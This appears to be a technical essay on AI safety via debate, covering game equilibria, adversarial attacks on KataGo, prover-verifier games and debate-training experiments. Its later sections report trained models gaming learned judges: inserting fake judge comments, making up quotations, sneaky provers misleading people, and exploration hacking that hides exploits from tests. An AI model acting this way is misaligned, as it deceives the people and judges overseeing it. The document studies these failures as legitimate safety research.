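If neither debater knows anything the other doesn't, a debate resembles chess, and depth-limited search is sound in principle. But debaters usually have private reasoning that the transcript doesn't show. Suppose a source that the proposer could cite is weak either in its data or in its author's independence, and only the proposer knows which. If the proposer cites it, the critic wins by attacking the right weakness and loses otherwise. If the proposer leaves it out, the proposer wins 75% of debates when the data are weak and 25% when the author is not independent. This is the coin-toss game with chances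 of winning instead of dollars. The critic should attack the data a quarter of the time, because of the proposer's chances of winning without the source, which don't appear in the transcript.

Safe subgame solving would need a list of everything the proposer might privately know. Such a list exists for poker, which has 1,326 possible hands, but not for debate. Developers could instead copy Ataraxos and train a network to predict a debater's private notes from the transcript, since they can read both sides' notes during training, but they would still lack a safety guarantee.

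There are also too many possible replies to compare, so a debater would have to search a short list that its own model writes. With ten candidate replies per turn and four statements of lookahead, it would write about 11,000 statements, or 5.6 million tokens, before choosing one. The search can't find a rebuttal that isn't on the list. Solving again after each real reply, as Libratus did, at least lets a debater respond to arguments it didn't foresee.

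Where the search stops, a model has to estimate how the judge would rule, and the search favours replies that the estimate rates too highly. Best-of-N, the simplest form of search, has the same weakness. It writes N drafts and keeps the one with the highest estimated score.

### Searching against a faulty judge

If the guesses are accurate and the judge has a blind spot, a debater that searches will find it sooner, without any further training. *AI Finds A Way* argues more generally that the same optimisation produces both brilliant strategies and exploits of a badly specified reward. Suppose each draft a proposer writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the judge. A single draft will rarely fool the judge, but a proposer that writes 1,000 drafts and recognises the trick when it appears will find one that works 63% of the time.

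The reply to this objection is that the critic searches too. Suppose one in 1,000 of the critic's drafts is a rebuttal that the judge accepts, the same rate at which the proposer finds a trick, and both sides write the same number of drafts. A trick succeeds if the proposer finds it and the critic doesn't find the rebuttal. The chance of this is 0.1% with one draft each, peaks at 25% with about 700, and falls below 0.01% with 10,000. So a little search on both sides can be worse than none, but a lot can be better. If the rebuttal is ten times rarer than the trick, the trick's chance of success peaks at just over 70% and is still 37% with 10,000 drafts each.

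If the judge accepts no rebuttal, the proposer's chance of success keeps rising towards 100%. Even perfect search can't help the critic then, because the judge's verdicts determine the payoffs even when they are wrong. The critic also has trouble if both debaters use the same model to predict the judge's verdicts, because the model may score the rebuttal the critic needs too low.

A developer could look for these effects on questions with known answers by giving both debaters more and more drafts and recording how often the judge is right. An early fall in accuracy wouldn't show that more search fails to help, because accuracy can fall at first even when search eventually helps, as in the example above. The test would have to continue until accuracy recovered or the developer ran out of computing power.

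## How far from equilibrium are the strongest self-play agents?

A program can beat all its usual opponents and still be almost maximally exploitable. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, lost 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in simulated robots and poker bots.

### Elo and exploitability

Researchers usually summarise match results as Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means a player should win ten games for every one it loses. The ratings assume that strength is transitive: a player who usually beats B should do even better against anyone B usually beats. They also depend on which players take part, whereas exploitability depends on a best-responding opponent, who may never have played a match.

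Suppose developers of the three-by-two debate rate proposers against a pool of critics who attack quotes 90% of the time. A proposer that always slips in a logical error wins 83% of its debates, while an honest one wins 60%. The dishonest proposer is so rated about 200 points higher, even though its exploitability is 0.4 and the honest proposer's is zero. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* warns of this problem with rating agents against fixed opponents.

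Head-to-head results can also be a poor guide to exploitability in trained agents. *Approximate exploitability* describes a Leduc hold'em match between a near-equilibrium strategy and an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 points per game, but a best response would have won about 2.4. The trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing moves at random. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares agents for a digital card game, Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against a trained best response, though the test used only one training run for each.

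In games without luck or hidden information, exploitability can fail to separate strong programs from weak ones. If a chess program always plays the same way and makes one losing mistake, an opponent who knows how to reach that mistake wins every game. *Approximate exploitability* points out that the program is then as exploitable as one that always resigns. In such games it is more informative to ask how hard the mistake is to find.

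### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) asked how far from equilibrium KataGo was. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time and had learned from about 57 million games of self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search improves on both. Search is measured in visits, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its rating would be more than 600 points above the best human's, so the best human should win at most about 3% of games against it.

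"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an adversary trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. An untrained network loses nearly every game to a strong program, which leaves it little to learn from, so training started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

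The first adversary used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by leading KataGo to pass while behind under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and trained a second adversary against the patched program with 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

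| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. If the players swap colours between games, each should win half at equilibrium. The result at 4,096 visits therefore implies an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50.

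The adversary wins because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. The adversary places a small group, lets KataGo surround it with connected stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search fixes many of these errors, but in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

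The adversary plays Go at a novice's level, reaching a rank of about 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games on a public server. A novice on the research team also beat it. Elo ratings cannot represent the resulting cycle, in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two programs that the best human players almost never beat. A Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on an online Go server, a version of KataGo, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the method against several more programs. KataGo had been public since 2019,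 and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program.

KataGo's developer tried the simplest defence, starting some self-play games from positions that contain rings. These games made up 0.08% of self-play in December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits, using 6% as much compute as that version's training. The new adversary used a different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The developer added positions from this attack and from a newer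 ring attack to the training data. Another adversary, which set up larger rings, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version with 65,536 visits.

The second defence was an arms race. For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each new KataGo usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds. The final adversary still won 42% of games against the final KataGo with 65,536 visits, after training with 26% as much compute. A separate adversary, which had not trained against the intermediate versions, used less than 5% of the compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore increased the compute needed to attack a KataGo that searches more. The successful attacks still used rings, but the rings varied in size, position and the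 stones inside them. Humans find all these variants about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo against one did not reliably help it against the next.

For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer suspected that it therefore judges a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The new program reached about the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. It lost 78% of games with 65,536 visits to a retrained version of the original adversary, and 2.5% with 512 visits to the adversary that had trained only against KataGo.

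This suggests that the cause is either self-play or something more general about deep learning. In self-play, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so neither has a reason to build the trap. Tseng and colleagues suggest population methods such as PSRO, which might discover the trap by themselves, but did not test these methods. They also note that finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence in the arms race. An attack method that needed less compute would let developers train against far more attacks.

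Later evidence from a fighting game partly supports population methods. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates exploitability by freezing each agent and training an opponent against it. League training and PSRO tended to produce agents that were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode. These opponents won more than 90% of matches against agents from a simpler method in which each side trained independently. People who played the trained agents could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and timing low kicks.

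### Falling robots and losing poker bots

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But earlier work had already found vulnerable self-play agents in quite different games, although those agents were not superhuman.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play against older versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. A blocker trained against the frozen runner won 86% of the time, after less than 3% as many training steps as the runner. The trained blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner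 won 99% of the time, but this made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker.

Retraining the runner cut this blocker's success to about 10%. A new blocker trained against the retrained runner then won at least as often as the old one originally had, this time by tripping the runner. The attack was much weaker in a sumo game between four-legged robots, where the adversary controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the runner and its self-play opponent were not at a global Nash equilibrium.

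Always folding is a clear yardstick for losses in two-player no-limit hold'em. It loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, because the player gives up one big blind in one seat and half of one in the other. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, less than 24 thousandths per hand separated the top three bots. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested the second and third of these, along with two older bots, against a simple exploiter called local best response. It uses the bot's own strategy to calculate how likely the bot is to hold each hand, then makes the bet that would earn the most if both players only checked or called from then on.

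Each of the four bots lost more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. Act1 was the least exploitable, though it had lost to Slumbot, another of the four, in the competition. Lisý and Bowling trace much of the weakness to the way the bots shrink the game by treating similar hands as identical. A bot that distinguished all hands but considered only a few bet sizes still lost 2,403 thousandths per hand to bets of other sizes. The tested bots all predate Libratus.

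### Training an approximate best response

Local best response relies on knowledge of poker. *Approximate exploitability* replaces that knowledge with a trained network, so its method works in other games. The tester trains an exploiter, which combines search with the network, against the frozen agent. In games with hidden information, the search samples that information using the agent's own strategy. As with any trained opponent, the exploiter's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability.

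The bound can be loose. *Approximate exploitability* compares the two methods on simple hold'em players whose exploitability is known exactly. The figures are in big blinds per game, summed over both seats.

| Frozen player | True best response | Trained exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

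Each method misses much of what the other finds. Small choices within one method also affect the result. Lisý and Bowling found that local best response won 619 thousandths of a big blind per hand from an older bot when allowed to bet from the first round, and 5,062 when allowed to bet only from the third. Against the bot that distinguished all hands, with both sides limited to the same few bets, local best response lost 536 per hand, although an exact best response would have won 90.

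An exploiter may also find no weaknesses because it never wins during training and so has no signal to learn from. *Approximate exploitability* gives this explanation for its results in chess, where the trained exploiter beat an agent that had received 50,000 training steps, but not versions with 100,000 or more. Those versions were not close to perfect play, since even the full agent could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above its fifth level.

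In the arms race on KataGo, for example, the adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. The final adversary beat all of those versions, even when KataGo searched a lot, so Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck during training. A developer who stopped after the fifth round would have had a program that only looked robust.

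Measured exploitability also depends on the adversary's training budget. Against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, the ring adversary won 65% of games once it had used 4.7% of KataGo's training compute, and 94% at 7.6%. For a long time before its win rate rose, its only visible progress was losing by fewer points. A test with a much smaller budget could have found almost no exploitability. In debate, a judge who gives probabilities instead of verdicts might reveal such progress earlier.

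A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that exploiters with more compute, a different starting point or a better training method would also fail. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which broadens the search by looking directly for varied situations that expose an agent's weaknesses, without training an exploiter. It can find weaknesses that a single exploiter would miss, but it can't show that none remain.

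### What the Go result means for debate

Go has much of what designers hope will make debate work. It is zero-sum, its rules settle every game exactly, and KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself. Yet KataGo was not close to equilibrium in the worst case. A zero-sum game and strong self-play results are therefore not enough to establish that debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, the first claim in Buhl and colleagues' safety case.

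Debate also lacks one of Go's advantages. When KataGo loses a ring of stones, the score reflects the mistake regardless of what its network had estimated. In a debate, the judge's verdict is the score, even when the verdict is wrong.

However, the KataGo result doesn't rule out getting close to equilibrium through training. KataGo's original training did not aim at robustness, and the arms race made attacks harder against a program that searches a lot. CFR+ came very close to equilibrium in limit hold'em, which is small enough to store. For games the size of Go, population methods remain a plausible way to do better than plain self-play.

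The result also doesn't show that debaters would usually be dishonest. KataGo plays very well against ordinary opponents, and its weakness mattered only once someone trained a program to look for it. Similarly, a debater could answer almost every question honestly even if some bad argument would beat it nearly every time. A developer who needs only a low error rate on ordinary questions can estimate that rate from questions with known answers, without claiming the debaters are at equilibrium.

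That estimate would become unreliable if someone began to search for the bad argument. Users could search by choosing their questions, and the Go expert's wins show that a person can learn such an attack from one program and use it on others. Continued training could also find the argument by chance and then reinforce it when it wins. Exploration hacking would be harder to detect, because the model could avoid the argument during testing as well as training. Developers could measure how much compute it takes to find the argument by training exploiters with increasing amounts of it, and could check whether an exploit found on one debater also works on others.

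## What does no-regret training promise with a learned judge?

Human judges are slow, so a developer may train a model to predict their verdicts and use its scores to reward the debaters. If this judge stays fixed, no-regret training still leads to an equilibrium of the game defined by the learned judge's scores, but that game may not reward honesty. If the judge learns alongside the debaters, it becomes a third player, and low regret no longer guarantees a Nash equilibrium.

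### A frozen judge

Suppose a frozen judge gives the proposer a score r between 0 and 1, and the critic receives 1 − r. The payoffs sum to 1 even if the judge is inaccurate. If each debater's average regret is at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium of the game with this judge's scores as payoffs.

A small fault in the judge can change that equilibrium completely. In the three-by-two debate, a fabricated quote wins 20% of the time when the critic attacks quotes. If a learned judge lets it win 40% of the time and makes no other errors, the critic's best mixture is to attack quotes 7/12 of the time. Against that mixture, each lie wins 60.8% of debates and honesty wins 60%. In the only equilibrium, the proposer is never honest. It fabricates a quote 7/12 of the time and otherwise makes a logical error. The equilibrium switches when the fabricated quote wins 37.5% of the time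 against a critic who attacks quotes, and below that rate the proposer is always honest.

More generally, if the learned judge's score is always within δ of an ideal judge's, average play is a (2ε + 2δ)-equilibrium of the ideal judge's game. In the three-by-two debate, errors of slightly more than 2.5 percentage points can make lying the equilibrium. The bound δ must also hold for every exchange the debaters could produce. A developer can measure the judge's average error on a sample of debates, but training moves the debaters towards exchanges where the error favours them.

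Penalties and bonuses can also make the game general-sum, though some are harmless. Suppose the developer lowers the proposer's reward for long answers. Adding the same amount to the critic's reward would make the rewards sum to one again without changing the critic's incentives, because the critic can't control the length of the proposer's answer. The games with and without this addition therefore have the same regrets and equilibria, so average play still approaches a Nash equilibrium. This argument fails when a penalty or bonus depends on what both sides do. Examples are a bonus for both debaters when both seem honest, and a length penalty in a debate of several turns, where the critic can provoke long replies.

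### A judge that keeps learning

Retraining the judge during debate training changes the payoffs from round to round. Suppose an honest answer always wins 60% of the time, and two tricks work in alternate rounds because each retraining fixes one and reopens the other. A proposer who always uses the trick that currently works wins every debate and has no regret. Its average strategy, which uses each trick half the time, wins only 50% against the judge's average verdicts, so the proposer would gain 10 percentage points by being honest. The proof for zero-sum games fails here because it averages the critic's strategies against a fixed table of payoffs.

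A judge with its own training objective is a third player. The debaters' payoffs may still add up to one, but the three players' payoffs don't add up to a constant. Low regret for all three players guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), which can consist entirely of dominated strategies. If they also have low swap regret, they reach a correlated equilibrium (CE).

### A bad equilibrium with no regret

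In a game between a prover and a judge, the prover supplies an answer and either shows work that the judge can check or only asserts the answer. The judge either checks the answer or accepts it based on its style. Each cell gives the prover's payoff and then the judge's.

| | Judge checks | Judge accepts on style |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable work | 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.6 |
| Bare assertion | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.6 |

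In one Nash equilibrium, the prover shows checkable work and the judge checks it. The prover's payoff would fall from 1 to 0.2 if it switched to bare assertion, and the judge's would fall from 1 to 0.6 if it relied on style. In another equilibrium, the prover makes a bare assertion and the judge accepts it based on style. The prover's payoff would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 if it showed its work, and the judge's would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 if it checked, because a bare assertion gives it nothing to check.

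Both players would be better off in the first equilibrium. But if they settle in the second, each has zero regret and zero swap regret from then on, so a developer who measures only regret can't tell which equilibrium they have reached.

Which equilibrium training reaches depends on where it starts. The prover does better by showing its work if the judge checks more than one answer in nine, and the judge does better by checking if the prover shows its work more than 20% of the time. Hedge learners who both start below these thresholds end in the bad equilibrium. If one starts above its threshold and the other below, the outcome depends on which crosses its threshold first. For example, if the prover initially shows its work 1% of the time, then with equal learning rates and very small steps, the players reach the good equilibrium only if the judge initially checks more than about 42.5% of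 the answers.

Freezing the judge removes the race between the two learners. A judge that always checked one answer in eight would be enough to make checkable work the prover's better choice, with a payoff of 0.7375 against 0.725 for assertion. If the judge were instead frozen at accepting every answer on style, assertion would permanently be the better choice.

### Letting the verifier commit first

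In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked which order of play rules out bad equilibria. In their game, a verifier answers a yes-or-no question with the help of a message from a more powerful prover. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier says yes, whether or not yes is correct. The goal is a proof system, in which some prover can convince the verifier to say yes whenever yes is correct, and no prover can convince it to say yes when the correct answer is no.

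The result depends on who commits to a strategy first:

- **Both at once.** Every proof system is a Nash equilibrium. But the players are also in equilibrium if the verifier ignores the prover, because neither can start using a protocol alone. This is the same problem as in the prover-judge game.
- **The prover.** The prover does best by revealing nothing. Suppose half of the true answers are yes. An uninformative prover leaves the verifier at 50% on every question. An informative one would move it to 0% whenever the answer is no, and the prover's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of yes, would then be infinite.
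- **The verifier.** Every equilibrium is a proof system, provided that the verifier commits before it sees the question. A verifier with a worse rule would gain by switching to a proof system, because the prover would respond with valid proofs.

If the verifier could choose its strategy after seeing the question, it could choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever was right, and learn nothing about checking.

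Anil and colleagues showed that gradient methods can find the good protocol in a toy problem they could analyse exactly, although for the verifier-first game they proved only that training converges from nearby starting points. They also trained networks on two algorithmic tasks. In one, the verifier had to detect a blue plus sign in an image. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates. When there was no plus sign, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it. The protocol still worked when they froze the verifier and optimised the messages directly to fool it. Verifiers trained with provers that always cooperated were easy to deceive.

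In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models solving grade-school maths problems. In each round, they first trained a small verifier to judge whether solutions written by provers from earlier rounds were correct. They then trained a larger prover, which they told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it was helpful, and with incorrect solutions when it was sneaky.

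Kirchner and colleagues' theorem also has the verifier commit first, but it assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. For neural networks, they have no guarantee of finding the equilibrium efficiently, and they describe their training as a search for an approximate local equilibrium. Alternating training also differs from committing first, because each verifier learns to beat existing provers without taking into account how the next prover would respond.

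Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training also produced a model that was better at misleading people. The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. To avoid it, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model to solve problems and a second to translate its solutions into a form that is easy to check.

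Both experiments used questions with known answers, which gave the verifier an incentive to check for correctness. Without known answers, a developer might train the verifier to predict human approval, and the verifier could then learn to judge by style alone.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, proved that the equilibria of several prover-verifier games correspond to valid proof systems. They also explain that training may not reach these Stackelberg equilibria, because they are defined by the worst-case loss, while training usually lowers the average loss over a sample of questions. A verifier that a prover could fool on one question in a million would have a tiny average loss but would fail the worst-case test.

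A developer could imitate commitment by training a new prover from scratch against each candidate verifier and keeping whichever verifier is most accurate after training. In the prover-judge game, the developer would compare a payoff of 1 for a judge that checks with 0.6 for one that accepts on style. But each candidate takes a full training run, and the developer needs questions with known answers to measure accuracy.

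### Several turns

Low regret is itself hard to achieve in general-sum games with many turns. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) studies games in which players move through a series of states and can react to everything they have seen. It proves that, unless PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms, no polynomial-time algorithm that each player runs independently can guarantee all of them low regret. This holds even if the algorithm's designer knows the game and there are only a few players.

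The proof uses the fact that a player can learn during a game which opponent it faces. Suppose the game repeats one hard payoff table many times, and training produces a modest number of versions of each player whose average play is a CCE. A player could watch its opponent's first moves, work out which version it faces and respond to that version for the rest of the game. In a CCE this earns nothing extra, so typical versions must already be playing close to a Nash equilibrium of the hard table. A fast no-regret algorithm would therefore find approximate Nash equilibria quickly, but finding them is PPAD-hard. The argument needs enough turns for the player to identify the version, so it matters less for a debate of four or five statements.

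*The Complexity of Approximate (Coarse) Correlated Equilibrium for Incomplete Information Games* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2024) gives a lower bound on the number of rounds needed to reach an approximate CCE. In a game with a single payoff table, Hedge needs a number of rounds logarithmic in the number of strategies. In general-sum game trees, polynomial-time learners need a number of rounds that grows almost as fast as a power of the tree's size, assuming PPAD has no quasi-polynomial algorithms. A debate in which the critic reads a 500-token statement has a tree with more than 10²³⁴⁹ nodes.

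### Preference games with two players and with more

The structure of some games makes low regret enough to find an equilibrium. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to write answers that people prefer to those of any other model. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) describes it as a symmetric constant-sum game between two models, which no-regret self-play can solve efficiently. At equilibrium, the model wins at least half the time against any other model.

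The method works even when no scoring rule can represent people's preferences. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds of users prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. At equilibrium, the model gives each answer a third of the time.

However, this is a frozen-judge game in which the users are the judge. If 51% of them prefer one flattering falsehood to every other answer, the equilibrium model always gives that falsehood.

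Cai and Zheng study models that offer several answers and let the user pick one. Suppose 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B. The two-player equilibrium is always to answer A, so a model that samples two answers from it offers A twice and still loses to B with 49% of users. They instead define a game with k + 1 players, in which each player offers one answer and wins if the user prefers it to all the others. With three players, the symmetric equilibrium gives A about 50.5% of the time. Two samples from this policy win about 87% of the time against either answer, if ties count as wins for the model. In general, k samples from the symmetric equilibrium of the (k + 1)-player game win at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

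Cai and Zheng know of no general guarantee that no-regret self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium with more than two players, but they show that the k/(k + 1) guarantee doesn't depend on reaching one. When k + 1 copies of a policy compete, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. If average regret is at most ε, any fixed answer wins at most 1/(k + 1) + ε of the time, on average, against the versions of the policy saved during training. So if a developer picks one of these versions at random for each question and draws k answers from it, those answers win against any fixed answer at least k/(k + 1) − ε of the time.

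Low regret is enough here because every equilibrium it can lead to has the property the designer wants. In the prover-judge game, low regret can lead to an equilibrium without that property.

Cai and Zheng show that a different two-player game, in which one player draws k answers and the other draws one, gives the same guarantee under broad assumptions about preferences. Methods for this game converge to an equilibrium without storing old versions of the policies. Their theorem proves convergence only in the limit and only for policies written as lists of probabilities, and they ran no experiments with language models.

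### Games with a shared goal

In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes its strategy, a single function shared by all players changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. The simplest case is a game in which all players receive the same reward. Each player can follow the gradient of its own payoff, and their combined updates increase the function until they reach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

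*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses this structure for a setting without debate. An AI agent proposes an action at each step and either carries it out ("play") or defers to a human ("ask"). At the same time, the human chooses to trust the agent or to oversee it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

Their first theorem assumes a potential game in which the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Then, if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in one situation, the human doesn't lose. The theorem holds the human's strategy fixed, so it compares asking and playing given how closely the human is already watching. Their second theorem assumes that the players share a reward that penalises asking, overseeing and unsafe actions. If at least one pair of strategies is completely safe, then the safe pair with the least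 oversight is an equilibrium as long as neither player may switch to something unsafe.

Neither theorem rules out a bad equilibrium. If the human always trusts, asking only lowers the agent's payoff, and if the agent always plays, overseeing only lowers the human's payoff. Always playing and always trusting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, however dangerous the actions are. Overman and Bayati also prove that a large enough penalty makes the best pair of strategies safe, but gradient training may stop at a worse equilibrium.

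In one of Overman and Bayati's examples, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock, without making clear who is invited or when access should end. Always playing and trusting earns −32 on average, because of the expected security violations. Stepping in only at the two risky points earns between 10 and 13 by the paper's costs, although they report about 21. At the second risky point, each player gains from stepping in only if the other does so more than about 10% of the time.

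Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on 114 scenarios of this kind. In the ten runs they call successful, both models stepped in at more than 99% of risky points on average and at less than 4% of safe ones. But the prompts told both models to step in when an action was risky, and at the start of training both already did so at about 85% of risky points. Training started far from the bad equilibrium, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether training that started near it would escape.

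## What has happened when models were trained to debate?

In the most detailed experiment so far, debate training made a model slightly more accurate on mathematics than training against the same judge without a critic did, and it kept accuracy from falling later in training. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge, and the researchers had to limit the length of its arguments. No study of trained debaters has measured exploitability, so we don't know how close any of them came to equilibrium.

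### Debaters with assigned sides

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first case in which training debaters made the judge more accurate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each debater defended an assigned answer, and only the debaters could read the passage. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, didn't learn from these debates. It picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often when the fully trained model debated itself than when an earlier version debated itself.

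Rebuttals contributed little to this result. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both answers by models that couldn't see each other's arguments. The main change from training was that debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the passage.

This game couldn't reward a debater for choosing the honest answer, because half of the debaters had to defend the wrong one. Win rates rose with longer training, so the debaters had probably not reached an equilibrium even of this restricted game.

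### A proposer and a critic on maths problems

Developers sometimes train a model using another model's verdicts as rewards, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The trained model may then learn to please the judge without doing the task well, which is known as reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic prevents this.

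Kenton and colleagues trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both sides. The proposer solved a competition-style maths problem, and the critic argued against the solution. A frozen judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether the final answer was correct. It voted eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so if the proposer won six, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded the model for matching them.

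| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that its peak is really higher than the peak without a critic, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used the same data to choose each run's best moment and to measure its accuracy then. This favours runs that stay near their best for a long time, as the debate runs did, because they have more chances of a lucky score.

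The difference was bigger after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell. The proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the proposer did not develop these tricks, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

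Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Accuracy would be misleading because, if 73% of solutions were correct, a judge who accepted everything would be right 73% of the time without distinguishing good solutions from bad. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

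Developers would keep only the proposer's first answer when they deployed the model. In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept a critic that lies, as long as its attacks make that answer correct and aligned. This is a weaker goal than the equilibrium Irving and colleagues hoped for, in which both sides tell the truth.

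### A critic that wins too easily

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length, and accuracy then collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer must write a solution that survives any attack.

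This collapse doesn't show that training moved away from an equilibrium. The models may have learned near-optimal play in a game whose judge no longer favored correct solutions much over wrong ones. Suppose a correct solution wins 2% of the time against a long-winded critic and a wrong one wins 1%. A proposer that is always wrong then earns only 0.01 less than it could, so it may be part of a 0.01-equilibrium.

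Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising critics that exceeded the limit. All three limits gave similar results. The limit changes the game, so any equilibrium the models approached is one in which critics must be brief and can't explain a subtle error that takes 400 words to describe. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to hack current judges unless developers restrict them.

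Even with a limit, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold text for emphasis. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words, the critic behaved worse, making up quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Giving the proposer a rebuttal raised accuracy with the weakened judge close to the level of the standard judge without rebuttals.

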